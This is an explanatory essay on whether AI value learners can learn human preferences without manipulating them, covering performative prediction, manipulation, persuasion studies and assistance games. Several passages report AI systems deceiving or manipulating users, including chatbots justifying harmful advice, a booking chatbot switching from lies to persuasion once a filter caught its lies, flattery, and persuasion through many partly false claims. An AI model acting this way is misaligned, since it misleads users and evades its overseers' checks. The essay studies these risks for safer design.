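Suppose the app earns a point whenever the driver follows its recommendation, and plans for two mornings. Today she would follow its advice with probability 0.6 if it recommended the river road and 0.5 if it recommended the main road. But recommending the main road today would change her taste and make her more predictable, so tomorrow she would follow the app's advice with probability 0.9. If the app recommended the river road today, or nothing, that probability would be 0.6.

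| Today's recommendation | Ordinary score | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|
| River road | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 |
| Main road | 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4 | 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 |

The ordinary app recommends the main road because doing so makes the driver easier to predict. The path-specific app gets no credit for changing her taste, so it recommends the road she is more likely to want today.

Now suppose the river road recommendation is the one that changes her taste. The path-specific scores stay the same, so the app still recommends the river road. Her taste changes as much as the ordinary app would have changed it in the first case, even though this app has no incentive to change it.

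Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with a simulated agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns a reward of 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way, and the agent can push him into a river. An ordinary agent pushes him in. The path-specific agent is scored as if he were still standing there, which makes the short way worthless, so it takes the long way. When the researchers made the agent act at random one time in ten, it sometimes pushed him in by accident and then took the short way, since he was no longer blocking it. They think this flexibility is often desirable, but the score also gives the agent no reason to pull him out of the river.

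Farquhar and colleagues also tried the method in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news recommender. It slowed the change in users' interests without much loss of accuracy, but did not stop it. Even random recommendations changed users' interests somewhat, because the simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw. An accurate recommender kept showing users the same topics, so it changed their interests faster. They conclude that removing an incentive makes a system safe only if unaimed actions are unlikely to do harm, which they say is hard to prove. Their example is a user who is most interested in the material that would radicalise her.

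The method doesn't fully avoid the baseline problem, since the designer still has to specify the default and how the person would develop under it. Experiments alone can't generally establish these effects over several steps, so the designer needs a simulation or further assumptions. But a mistake does less damage than it would in an influence budget. If the estimate of the driver's natural taste is wrong, the app may recommend the wrong road. It still gains nothing by changing her, as long as the estimate doesn't depend on what the app does. It also has no incentive to keep her as she is. Krueger and colleagues consider this an advantage over penalising all change, because people should be free to change their minds in response to good arguments or evidence.

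Unintended side effects also occur in language models. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that tuning models for warmth raised the chance of a wrong answer by about 7.6 percentage points on ordinary questions and about 11 points on questions that included the user's own belief. The extra errors weren't necessary for warmth, but anyone who trusted these models would have picked up more false beliefs.

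The proposal that only influence with an aim is interference therefore leaves out too much. An incentive to change someone also doesn't show that a system is interfering. For example, Carroll, Chan and colleagues mention a program that orders maths exercises to help pupils learn, so its objective rewards changes in what they believe.

### Accurate about people it has changed

A learner can change people even if its developers only measure what people do, report it honestly and correct their mistakes. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies predictions that affect the outcomes they are about. For example, if a bank predicts that a borrower may default and charges her more interest, she becomes more likely to default. When such predictions go wrong, developers usually collect new data, refit the model and repeat. Each refit minimises the error on data that the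 previous model has already affected, without counting the new model's effect on the next batch.

Suppose an app shows all the drivers in a town a forecast of the share who will take the river road. Without a forecast, 30 per cent take it. Some drivers like to do what others do, so each percentage point in the forecast adds half a point to the actual share:

actual share = 0.3 + 0.5 × forecast

On the first day the developers show no forecast and record a share of 0.3. They publish 0.3 as the next forecast, and the share rises to 0.45. They correct the forecast to 0.45, and the share rises to 0.525. Each correction halves the distance to 0.6, where the process settles because 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6. The forecast is then exactly right, and twice as many people take the river road as before the app arrived, though nobody intended this and no score rewarded it.

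The final forecast does not reveal what people would have done without it. Compare this town with one where drivers ignore the forecast and one where they avoid crowds, so that each point in the forecast subtracts half a point from the share:

| Share taking the river road | Drivers follow others | Drivers ignore the forecast | Drivers avoid crowds |
|---|---|---|---|
| With no forecast | 30% | 60% | 90% |
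| After the first forecast | 45% | 60% | 45% |
| After the second forecast | 52.5% | 60% | 67.5% |
| After the third forecast | 56.25% | 60% | 56.25% |
| When the forecast settles | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The forecast ends up at 60 per cent in all three towns and is equally accurate in each. If a value learner treated these shares as evidence of which road people like, it would reach the same conclusion about all three. But it would have discovered an existing pattern in the second town and helped to produce one in the other two. A learner's accuracy therefore doesn't show that it found a value instead of producing it.

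Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey of later research, *Performative Prediction* (2023), compares settled models of this kind to echo chambers, because the data they generate never give a reason to doubt them. The early rounds would have given the developers a clue, since the share moved whenever the forecast did, but a new bridge or a week of rain could also have moved it. Once the forecast has settled, the developers have no more changes to compare. They would have to change the forecast deliberately or hide it from some drivers to find out how much of the 60 per cent they caused.

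Perdomo and colleagues prove that refitting settles on a single model if people react weakly enough to the predictions and the measure of error meets certain conditions. If people react more strongly, the final model can depend on the starting one. Suppose 80 per cent of drivers take the river road whenever the forecast is above half, and 20 per cent whenever it is below. A forecast of either 80 or 20 per cent would then be accurate if published, and the first forecast the developers publish determines which one comes true.

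The influence would be worse if it had an aim. Suppose the developers of the first town's app wanted the smallest average squared error in predicting each driver's choice, and took the forecast's influence into account. The accurate forecast of 0.6 has an average squared error of 0.24. A forecast of 1 would raise the share to 0.8 and have an error of 0.20. It would be 20 percentage points too high, but drivers are easier to predict when more of them make the same choice. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning. A rule against aimed influence would stop the developers from steering the town to 80 per cent, but it would allow the refitting that moved it from 30 to 60 per cent without such an aim.

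### Finding out what a system aims at

To apply the proposal, someone also has to establish whether a particular system's influence is aimed. In their 2023 paper on manipulation, Carroll and colleagues separate four properties that people often run together:

- There is an incentive if influencing the person raises the system's reward, or lowers its error, during training.
- There is intent if it makes sense to understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the influence will serve some objective.
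- The influence is covert to the extent that the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her.
- The influence is harmful if it leaves her worse off.

The incentive is usually the easiest of these to investigate, at least for a developer who knows how the system was trained. She can draw a causal diagram and look for a path from the system's actions through the person to the score. A path shows that the system may gain by influencing the person, but training may not have exploited it. The diagram also has to represent the person's beliefs and preferences separately, and a trained system may not make that distinction. Even without such a path, a language model can learn manipulative behaviour by imitating novels and internet posts.

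Intent is harder to establish. One definition that Carroll and colleagues discuss requires that the system had alternatives, could recognise the result, foresaw that its action would cause that result and benefited from it. We can't directly observe what a language model foresees or what counts as a benefit to it. Williams and colleagues read the reasoning that their chatbots wrote before answering. In it, the chatbots almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, and they often showed a willingness to deceive people for their own good. But a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reaches its answer, so the researchers drew no firm conclusion about intent.

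It might work better to test behaviour, by blocking the way a system has been influencing someone and seeing whether it switches to another. The booking chatbot did switch from lying to talking people out of their trips, but only after further training, so this is better evidence of an incentive than of a plan. Legal systems disagree on whether intent should matter. Carroll and colleagues note that the legal definition of market manipulation requires intent in the United States but not in the United Kingdom.

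Asking people whether a system influenced them may not reliably measure covertness, because they may misunderstand how the system works and the question itself may encourage them to say yes. People can also notice influence without knowing its cause. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes ChatGPT users who recognised that it was flattering them but disagreed about why. Some attributed the flattery to training on human ratings, many thought the company had done it deliberately to keep people using the product, and others held users responsible.

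Researchers outside a company have even less information, because recommender companies rarely give them access to their systems, and a demonstration of manipulation could damage a company's reputation. Even full access wouldn't settle whether a change was harmful. For example, when a government registers people as organ donors unless they opt out, many more people are registered, largely because changing a default takes effort. The aim is explicit and the result may save lives, but Carroll and colleagues point out that one could still call the policy harmful because it bypasses people's deliberation.

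## Deciding which influence is legitimate

One objection to opt-out organ donation is that it bypasses people's deliberation. This objection concerns how the policy influences people, not how much or why. Under the last of the five meanings of "only observing", a learner may change people's values if it does so in ways that some stated standard accepts. This meaning comes closest to what people care about, but a learner may be unable to follow such a standard without already knowing much of what it was built to learn.

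### The circularity argument

The argument goes as follows:

1. A value learner that is any use influences people.
2. A rule against all influence would therefore rule out useful value learning, so the rule has to allow some influence and forbid the rest.
3. Which influence to allow depends on human values.
4. The learner therefore needs some of the values it was built to learn before it can learn them safely.

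A learner can learn about people's values without influencing anyone, for example by reading a dead woman's letters. But its findings are no use until somebody acts on them, and acting on them will influence someone.

A designer could limit how much a learner influences people, or remove its incentive to change them, without deciding which changes are good. These rules may be worth having as crude protection, but a limit on the amount of influence treats a flood warning and a lie alike if they affect a driver equally, and removing the incentive to change people would rule out a program that teaches mathematics. A designer who wants to allow teaching but not deception still has to specify how they differ.

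The claim that this difference depends on values is harder to assess. Arbital's *Value-laden*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, calls a category value-laden if a machine couldn't reliably identify it without knowing a lot about human goals. In its example, people want an AI to cure cancer without important side effects, and which side effects are important depends on what people care about. "Manipulation" seems to be value-laden too.

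A rule such as "never state a falsehood" mentions no values, and a machine could follow it by checking facts, but somebody needed values to choose the rule, and the machine may need them to extend it. Suppose a system says only true things but selects them to give the driver a false impression. Whether the rule should cover this depends on why lying is wrong. The forum post *Learning Extensible Human Concepts Requires Human Values* raises the same difficulty for a proposal to teach a machine human concepts through factual questions, such as whether a diamond is on its pedestal, and leave all value judgements to people.

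The conclusion might mean that the learner must already know people's values, which would make safe value learning impossible. Or it might mean only that somebody must give the learner a few value judgements at the start, such as a ban on lies, threats and drugs, and that it can learn the rest while obeying them. The second reading describes an ordinary design task, whose difficulty depends on how many judgements the learner needs.

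### One record of behaviour, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that a learner needs at least some. They divide a person into a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns what she wants into behaviour and includes all her habits, biases and mistakes. Her policy π is the result:

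p(R) = π

They assume that the learner knows π perfectly, so that it can predict what she would do in every situation and has nothing left to learn by watching. It still has to divide π into p and R, and a great many pairs fit. The driver who took the river road on 80 mornings out of 100 could be any of these people:

| Planner | Reward function | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Usually takes the road she likes better (β = 1) | River road better by 1.39 | She likes the river road |
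| Usually takes the road she likes less (β = −1) | Main road better by 1.39 | She keeps acting against her own wishes |
| Takes the river road 80 per cent of the time, whatever she wants | Both roads worth nothing | She doesn't care which road she takes |

All three predict the same mornings. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. Their proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behaviour. Watching her therefore can't rule out any reward function. Using an earlier theorem, they add that whatever a machine then does on her behalf, its loss under some reward function is at least half the loss from the worst possible mistake.

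A preference for the simplest explanation that fits doesn't rule out the second and third drivers, although it is the usual justification for dismissing them as far-fetched. Armstrong and Mindermann find this when they measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing. Any planner and reward function that fit a driver's behaviour can be run together to produce it, so the pair can't be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The pair whose planner ignores her wishes is a program for her behaviour with a line or two added, so it is about as simple as any pair can be. The driver who acts against her wishes differs from the one who follows them by only two minus signs, so she is hardly more complicated.

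They also argue that the sensible explanation is more complicated than these absurd ones, because it has to specify which of her actions were mistakes and how large each mistake was. In one experiment they cite, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a buyer's values would have to include how much of each price was error. People also disagree about such judgements. One psychologist found systematic differences in how Americans and Indians accounted for the same behaviour. This part of the argument is a conjecture, and it depends on using a reasonable programming language, since the sensible explanation could have the shortest program in a contrived one.

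A learner might do better if it could study how a person reaches her decisions. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob is betting confidently, and she matches his bet. She may want money and think, from the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win and think, from his manner, that he will. Her action is the same either way, but the procedure in her head would show whether she was estimating her chances from the cards or from his behaviour. This only works if the learner knows which parts of the procedure represent the cards and which represent Bob, and the parts of a brain are not labelled.

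The remaining option is to give the learner what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. These are assumptions about what people are likely to want, or about what counts as roughly rational, that no amount of observation could supply. Armstrong and Mindermann think people must share many of them, since people often agree about when someone else is being irrational. They also hope that a small set would let a learner infer the rest from enough data. If they are right, only the milder reading of the circularity argument holds.

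### The same person, overridden or served

Whether an influence counts as manipulation also depends on the choice between planners. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and concludes from their purchases that they really like the products. In a second appendix, they present a small model of this, in which a machine can leave a person alone or make her behave as if she had a different reward function of the machine's choosing.

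Suppose that a woman saves her money if the machine leaves her alone, and spends it all on lottery tickets if the machine interferes. Three explanations fit her behaviour in both conditions:

- She acts rationally throughout, and what she wants after the interference is lottery tickets. The machine is serving her.
- She wants savings throughout, and the interference has stopped her from acting on that wish. The machine has overridden her.
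- The interference has taken control of her actions, but lottery tickets happen to be what she wants in that condition anyway.

The learner can rule out only that the manipulated woman both still wants savings and still acts rationally, because then she wouldn't be buying the tickets. The formalism can describe her equally well as getting what she wants or as having lost control of her life.

Armstrong and Mindermann propose to detect whether a machine has overridden a person by measuring regret, which is how far her results fall short of the best available, as scored by her reward function. If a machine manipulates her into buying lottery tickets instead of saving, regret is high if the function values savings, but zero if it values lottery tickets after the interference. The test therefore works only after somebody has decided what she really wants. It also has no natural baseline for zero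 overriding, so a machine that fails to make her perfectly rational counts as overriding her too. They acknowledge in a footnote that the model doesn't yet capture "mental integrity" or "self-determination", the ideas most people would use to explain what is wrong with the interference.

Even a machine that is nearly certain she wants savings may interfere. Suppose it is 99 per cent sure that she has been overridden and gives a 1 per cent chance that she wants the tickets. Leaving her alone is worth 10. The machine can choose a new wish for her that is so easy to satisfy that fulfilling it would be worth 300 if she really had it. Judged by the savings standard, her result would fall only from 10 to 8. Interfering is then worth 0.01 × 300 + 0.99 × 8, or 10.92, so the machine interferes. If she was not fully rational to begin with, the machine can gain without this gamble by taking over her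 decisions and pursuing her own goals more efficiently than she does.

### A pleasant conversation

People do have firm views about some kinds of influence. Armstrong (2017) points out in *New circumstances, new values?* that almost nobody objects to a pleasant ten-minute conversation with someone who disagrees with them, and that most people think it wrong to brainwash others into perfect obedience. He then asks what happens when a pleasant ten-minute conversation also brainwashes someone. No human can rewrite most people's goals in ten minutes, but an AI might learn to. People have fallen in love in less time than that, and nobody knows how hard it would be to make that happen on purpose.

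If a learner asked people whether it could have short, friendly conversations with them, they would say yes, and their behaviour would confirm it. Armstrong argues that this consent depends partly on an unspoken belief that such conversations have fairly weak effects. A learner that relied on people's choices, their stated wants, or even their stated views on how they want to be influenced would record the consent but miss the belief. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), a podcast interview, he calls the general problem "model splintering", meaning that the concepts on which someone built a goal break down in new circumstances. In this case, conversations used to be both friendly and fairly weak, so people never had to say which of those qualities they were approving.

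Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) have since measured how persuasive a short conversation with an AI can be. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

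| Human persuaders | Shift compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI systems moved people by about 13 points. Of the participants who had opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to the groups of people. The debaters included four world champions, had helped to choose the topics and had spent about eight paid hours on research. When 43 of them returned after practising against the AI that had beaten them, they were still about 4 points behind it. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, an AI raised the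 average gift by about 21 pence and professional fundraisers raised it by about 7. People also rated the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the fundraisers.

These effects fall short of brainwashing. The experiments measured policy opinions and small donations, both of which can change without a change in what someone values for its own sake. The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 of the participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would make the effects last or add up.

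The way the AI persuaded people is more troubling for anyone who wants to allow influence by "reasons openly given". It mostly won by making more factual claims. An unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation. When the researchers limited it to human message lengths and typing speeds, it made about 12 and did no better than the debaters who had practised. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false. Someone can therefore enjoy a conversation, find it informative, and change her mind for reasons she could state, without knowing that some of those reasons were untrue. That conversation would still look like a model of legitimate influence by the standard of openly given reasons.

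### Values that ought to be able to change

In a series of forum posts on what she calls the value change problem, Nora Ammann argues that people's deepest values can change. If they never did, a learner could find those values once and judge every influence by whether it served them. Her main argument, in *Premise one* (Ammann, 2023), is that people have limited minds and keep encountering things they never imagined. For example, nobody could have held a view about artificial wombs before someone thought of them, so people who form such a view have acquired a new value.

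Ammann distinguishes between replacing a value, adding one and refining one. Someone who gives up meat because she has come to care about animals has replaced a value. Someone who thought honesty meant not saying false things may refine that value by coming to think that it also forbids misleading people with true ones. Ammann counts refinement as a real change because it could have gone differently. A child who hates violence might grow up to be a pacifist, or might decide that only a strong state can keep the peace, and nothing in the child determines which. Ammann also draws on the philosophers L. A. Paul, who describes experiences such as becoming a parent that change people in ways they can't foresee, and Agnes Callard, who describes people who set out to acquire a value whose point they can only dimly see, such as a love of fine cooking.

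One objection is that only shallow values change. If I like chocolate and discover that the yellow box is empty, I lose interest in the box but like chocolate as much as before. Similarly, a man who learns to love poetry may just have found a new source of pleasure. Ammann replies that anyone can explain away any change by inventing a deeper value behind it, and that a value as abstract as pleasure doesn't help to predict whether he will take up poetry or jazz. People may still have fixed values, but this suggests that those values would be too general for a learner to use in deciding which influences to avoid, because a cult and a poetry class can both offer pleasure.

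If values change anyway, a learner can also do harm by preventing them from changing. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a workshop paper, makes the same case, arguing that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones. A recommender that only shows a 20-year-old what she enjoyed at 19 follows her recorded preferences, but it may keep her from finding out that she likes poetry. A designer who is unsure whether some form of influence is legitimate therefore can't assume that forbidding it is harmless. Leaving someone as she is does seem less serious than manipulating her, at least while friends, books and boredom can still change her mind, but that is less reassuring if one system chooses most of what she reads.

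### Testing the standards on a patient

Ruth, a lawyer, goes to a therapist because she is exhausted and wants to keep working 80 hours a week. She has wanted to become a partner in her firm since she was a student, largely to please her father. The therapist repeatedly asks what she would do if her father had no opinion. After eight months she no longer wants to be a partner. She takes a quieter job, sees less of her father and says she has never been happier. The therapist could be a person or a chatbot.

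A learner could judge this change by the process that produced it. *Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*, a later post in the series on value change, treats a change as illegitimate when something significantly impedes a person's ability to determine it and correct its course. Ruth chose to go, knew that the therapist would ask about her life and could have stopped in any week, so the therapy seems to pass. However, therapy also changes the part of her that would do the correcting. By the fifth month she may have had no wish to stop because the earlier sessions had worked, much as a cult member who is free to leave may never want to. The difference must be that the cult damaged its member's judgement and the therapist improved Ruth's. To tell damage from improvement, the learner has to decide what good judgement looks like, which would need a normative assumption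 of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

Asking whether Ruth would have agreed beforehand gives a different answer. If someone had told her at the first session that she would end up not wanting the partnership, she would have walked out. This test protects her from brainwashing, but it also gives her earlier self a veto over everything she might learn about herself. It works least well just before one of Paul's transformative experiences, because people can't know what they are agreeing to or refusing.

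If the learner asks Ruth afterwards, she approves, but this doesn't show that the influence was legitimate, because a perfectly brainwashed person would approve too. More thorough brainwashing would produce warmer approval, so a system judged by its users' later approval would have an incentive to brainwash them thoroughly. Requiring both the earlier and the later Ruth to agree, in the spirit of the unambiguous-desirability rule, would guard against this, but it would also forbid her therapy.

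A more promising approach is to ask people how they are willing to be influenced, rather than what they are willing to become. Ruth might say at the start that the therapist may question anything she believes, but may not lie to her, hide what he is trying to do or turn her against her family. She can have these preferences without knowing where the therapy will lead, and they allow for changes she didn't expect. But they may be hard to apply. The therapist never criticised her father, but she sees less of him now, and people who value family duty more could reasonably say that the therapist broke the agreement. Her preferences about influence can also change during therapy, so the learner has to decide whether to follow the ones she began with.

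The next table applies these tests to Ruth's therapy, brainwashing, and a hypothetical version of Armstrong's conversation in which an AI rewrites Ruth's goals in ten minutes.

| Test | Therapy | Brainwashing | Ten-minute conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could she direct the process and stop it? | Mostly | No | In principle, but she had no reason to until it was over |
| Would she have agreed beforehand, knowing the result? | No | No | No |
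| Does she approve afterwards? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does the method fit what she said about being influenced? | Arguably | No | Yes, if she said that friendly talk was fine |

The process and Ruth's preferences about influence distinguish the therapy from the brainwashing, but neither her earlier nor her later verdict does, so there is good reason to build on the first two. But both of these permit the conversation, or nearly do, because people developed their ideas about consent and control for dealing with one another. Ruth could add that nobody may change her goals without her understanding how. This would help if the learner could tell whether she understood or only felt that she did. Hackenburg and colleagues found that feeling one had learned a lot was as closely associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

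### Whether a vague boundary is good enough

The distinction between legitimate and illegitimate influence may still be useful. People can't say exactly when teasing becomes cruelty, but they recognise many clear cases of cruelty. It is similarly clear that telling the driver about a flood is acceptable and drugging her is not. A designer could permit clearly acceptable influence, forbid clearly unacceptable influence, and have the learner leave people alone or consult someone when it is unsure. The learner would start with a few value judgements that nearly everyone shares and, much like a parent, teacher or therapist, could use what it learned under them to settle more cases later. This is how the milder reading of the circularity argument would work in practice, and it isn't viciously circular.

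A vague boundary between legitimate influence and manipulation works for people partly because most of what they do lies far from it. A system that gains from influencing people won't stay away from the boundary. Suppose there are 1,000 ways to word a recommendation, and the designer's rule wrongly permits ten that most people would call manipulative. A system that chooses its words for unrelated reasons will use one of those ten about 1 per cent of the time. A system that tests every permitted wording and keeps the one that changes people most may use one of them every time, because manipulative wordings are likely to be among the most effective. Williams and colleagues' booking chatbot did much the same once a filter caught its lies. Removing the incentive to change people therefore makes a vague boundary much safer, though a boundary is still needed.

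The other weakness is that clear cases may not stay clear. In 2017, friendly conversation was about as safe an example of acceptable influence as anyone could name. It probably still is, as long as its effects fade as they did in the persuasion experiments. But if a later system's effects lasted, or built up over many conversations, the list of permitted influences would allow something few people had meant to approve. Designers can deal with this only by measuring how each new system's conversations affect people, which requires letting the system influence somebody, and revising the list when the results change.

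## Learning from older records, or cooperating openly

Two strategies might avoid the need for an exact boundary between legitimate influence and manipulation. One is to give the learner only evidence from before it existed, which it can't have influenced. The other is to accept that the learner takes part in people's lives, tell them so, and let them act on that knowledge.

### Reading preferences from a room

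Evidence from before the learner includes old letters, trips drivers made before they had an app, and the way people have arranged their homes and towns. This evidence stays the same whatever the learner does next, like the reward that somebody wrote in the envelope an hour ago.

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) explains how a robot could infer people's preferences from their surroundings. By the time the robot starts work, the people who live there have already arranged the home to suit themselves. Jeon and colleagues illustrate the idea with a robot that can reach its goal by a paved path or across a carpet. If the carpet is spotless, people have presumably kept off it, so the robot should too, even though it never saw anyone take either route.

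In the main example, Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase in the way. The vase is unbroken, although she has been walking around the room for some time. Suppose she has crossed the room five times and could always go through the vase or around it by equally short routes. If she didn't care about the vase, the chance of it surviving all five trips would be only 1 in 32. If she cared, she would have gone around it every time. A robot that initially considered both hypotheses equally likely should now be about 97 per cent sure that she cares.

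The algorithm does this for many possible reward functions at once:

1. The designer gives the robot a list of features that might matter to Alice, such as broken vases and carpets, a model of how actions change the room, and the number of steps for which she has been acting.
2. For any set of weights w on those features, the algorithm works out how Alice would have behaved, assuming that she chooses noisily.
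3. It then adds up the probabilities of all the courses of events that would have left the room in its present state, s₀:

P(s₀ | w) = Σ P(course of events | w), summed over all courses that end in s₀

4. It adjusts the weights to find the ones that best explain the room, allowing for what the designer thought likely beforehand.
5. The robot adds the inferred reward to the reward for its instructions and maximises the total.

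Shah and colleagues compared this robot with three others in small simulated rooms. The first only followed its instructions. The second also lost points for any change to the room's features. The third used relative reachability, a penalty that Krakovna and colleagues proposed for changes that put other states of the world out of reach.

| Test | Instructions only | Penalty for any change | Penalty for lost options | Inference from the room |
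|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the direct path | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Moving toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apples to harvest, with no instructions | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Train needs a battery that the instructions don't mention | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Vase that Alice never had reason to pass | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

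The robot penalized for any change immediately broke the toy train to keep it in place. The robot that inferred Alice's reward left the train running, because the train's exact position did not help explain the state of the room. After seeing two apples in a basket, it picked more. When it found a running train and one battery missing, it concluded that Alice wanted the train to run, and delivered the remaining battery when the train needed it. It also concluded that she disliked batteries, because either explanation would leave the room looking much the same. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021) reports that a later version of the algorithm behaves the same way in these rooms.

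### What older records leave out

The robot failed the last test because Alice had no reason to go near the vase. The vase would have survived whether or not she cared about it, so its survival was no evidence either way. The robot gave the vase a weight of almost zero and broke it. When the researchers didn't tell the robot where Alice had started, it avoided the vase, because from some starting points she would have had to walk around it. The robot behaved better with less information only because it considered journeys that Alice never made.

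The robot also has to know how long Alice has been acting. If it overestimates the time, it becomes more confident that she wants the vase intact, which does little harm. But it also underestimates how much she likes apples, because picking only two in 100 steps suggests little interest in them. Shah and colleagues found that when the robot assumed too long a time, it learned what to avoid better than what to do.

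Their rooms were much simpler than a real home. The robot knew exactly how the room worked, and the researchers had chosen the features for it. Without that knowledge, it is hard to tell whether a person produced a feature of the room or it would have been there anyway. Even with it, people can value things they did nothing to bring about, and Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere. People also live with many things they dislike. An ugly carpet may stay because the landlord chose it or because a new one costs too much.

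An old record also doesn't show what people would choose in situations they had never faced. The driver's trips from before she had an app won't show whether she would like a new road through the wood, and nobody writing a letter in 1950 discussed artificial wombs in any detail. If she has since changed her mind, even a perfectly accurate record shows wishes she no longer has. A learner that keeps acting on it risks the lock-in that Carroll and colleagues describe. Shah and colleagues notice a small version of this conflict when Alice asks the robot to change something in a room, because the reward inferred from the room usually favours keeping it as it is.

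Newer records avoid some of this, but other machines may have influenced them. Suppose an earlier robot was programmed to stay off Alice's carpet and did all her fetching and carrying for a year. A new robot would find the carpet spotless and might conclude that Alice cares about it, when the carpet's condition reflects only the old robot's programming.

Text has the same problem, because many people now draft messages and reviews with a language model, and what someone wrote last year may partly reflect what the model suggested. Suppose 60 per cent of the reviews that drivers write alone favour the river road, but 90 per cent of those written with an AI do, because the AI tends to mention scenery. If a fifth of all reviews are AI-assisted, 66 per cent of the total will favour the river road. A learner could leave out the AI-assisted reviews if it could identify them, but other drivers read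 them too, and some will repeat their opinions in reviews they write without help.

A designer could end the archive in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. That would exclude most text by language models, though recommender systems had already been influencing what people watched and read for years. The archive would also contain nothing about what people have wanted since then. Someone who was 14 at the cut-off, for example, is now an adult. The designer therefore has to choose between a record that other machines have influenced and one that becomes more outdated every year.

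Shah and colleagues suggest that when the inferred reward conflicts with Alice's instructions, the robot could tell her and ask her about it. Asking would probably be better than guessing how to weigh her past against her request, but the robot would no longer rely only on evidence from before it arrived.

### Why a person should teach

The assistance game that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed puts this exchange at the centre of value learning. It has two players, a person and a robot, and the following parts:

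- a set of possible states of the world, and a set of actions for each player
- a rule that gives the probability of the next state, given the present state and both players' actions
- a set of possible reward functions, of which one is correct
- probabilities for the starting state and the correct reward function, which both players know
- a discount factor, which may give later rewards less weight.

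At the start, only the person learns the correct reward function. At each step, both players see the state, choose an action, and then see what the other did. Both receive the same reward, calculated from her reward function. The robot therefore scores well only by giving her what she wants, and she benefits if it finds out what that is. Nobody has to program the robot to learn or tell the person to teach, because both behaviors follow from the shared reward.

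Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which the two make office supplies. A paperclip is worth w to the person and a staple is worth 1 − w. The robot begins by treating every value of w between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The person makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose w is 0.49, so that she likes staples very slightly more. If the robot assumes she is simply making whatever she values most, her two main options compare as follows:

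| She makes | Her items are worth | The robot concludes | The robot makes | Its items are worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | w is below 0.5, and 0.25 on average | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | w is 0.5 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

If she were alone, she would make two staples, but the robot would then far overestimate how much she likes staples. By making one of each, she gives up 0.02 and gains 4.1 from the robot's better choice. Two staples lead to a total of 92 × (1 − w) and one of each leads to 51, so she should make one of each whenever w is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 to 0.55. A person acting alone would make one of each only if w were exactly 0.5.

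In a second test, a simulated person guided a robot around a map with several areas of high reward. When she acted only for herself, she went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the others. When she was teaching, she visited more of them, and the robot learned the rewards more accurately. Across 500 randomly chosen reward functions, the robot did better after teaching on every measure the researchers used. Teaching worked best when the robot expected moderate noise in her behaviour. If it expected her to act at random, it learned nothing from her, and if it expected perfection, it couldn't distinguish between the many reward functions that predicted the same route.

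*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a faster way of solving the game, which works on larger problems and allows for people who don't act rationally. The person still taught the robot in these larger games, and the robot achieved a higher reward for her by recognising that she was teaching.

All of this assumes that the two players can coordinate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate the best pair of policies as if a single planner could program both the robot and the person, and they acknowledge that this is clearly impossible. A real person may teach in a way the robot doesn't expect, or may not teach at all.

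### Mistaking acting for teaching

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask what happens when a robot misunderstands what a person is doing. In their example, a robot knows that it may walk on the pavement but not whether it may walk on the grass. If the grass is allowed, a person who is only trying to get somewhere uses the pavement and the grass equally, while a person teaching the robot always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed.

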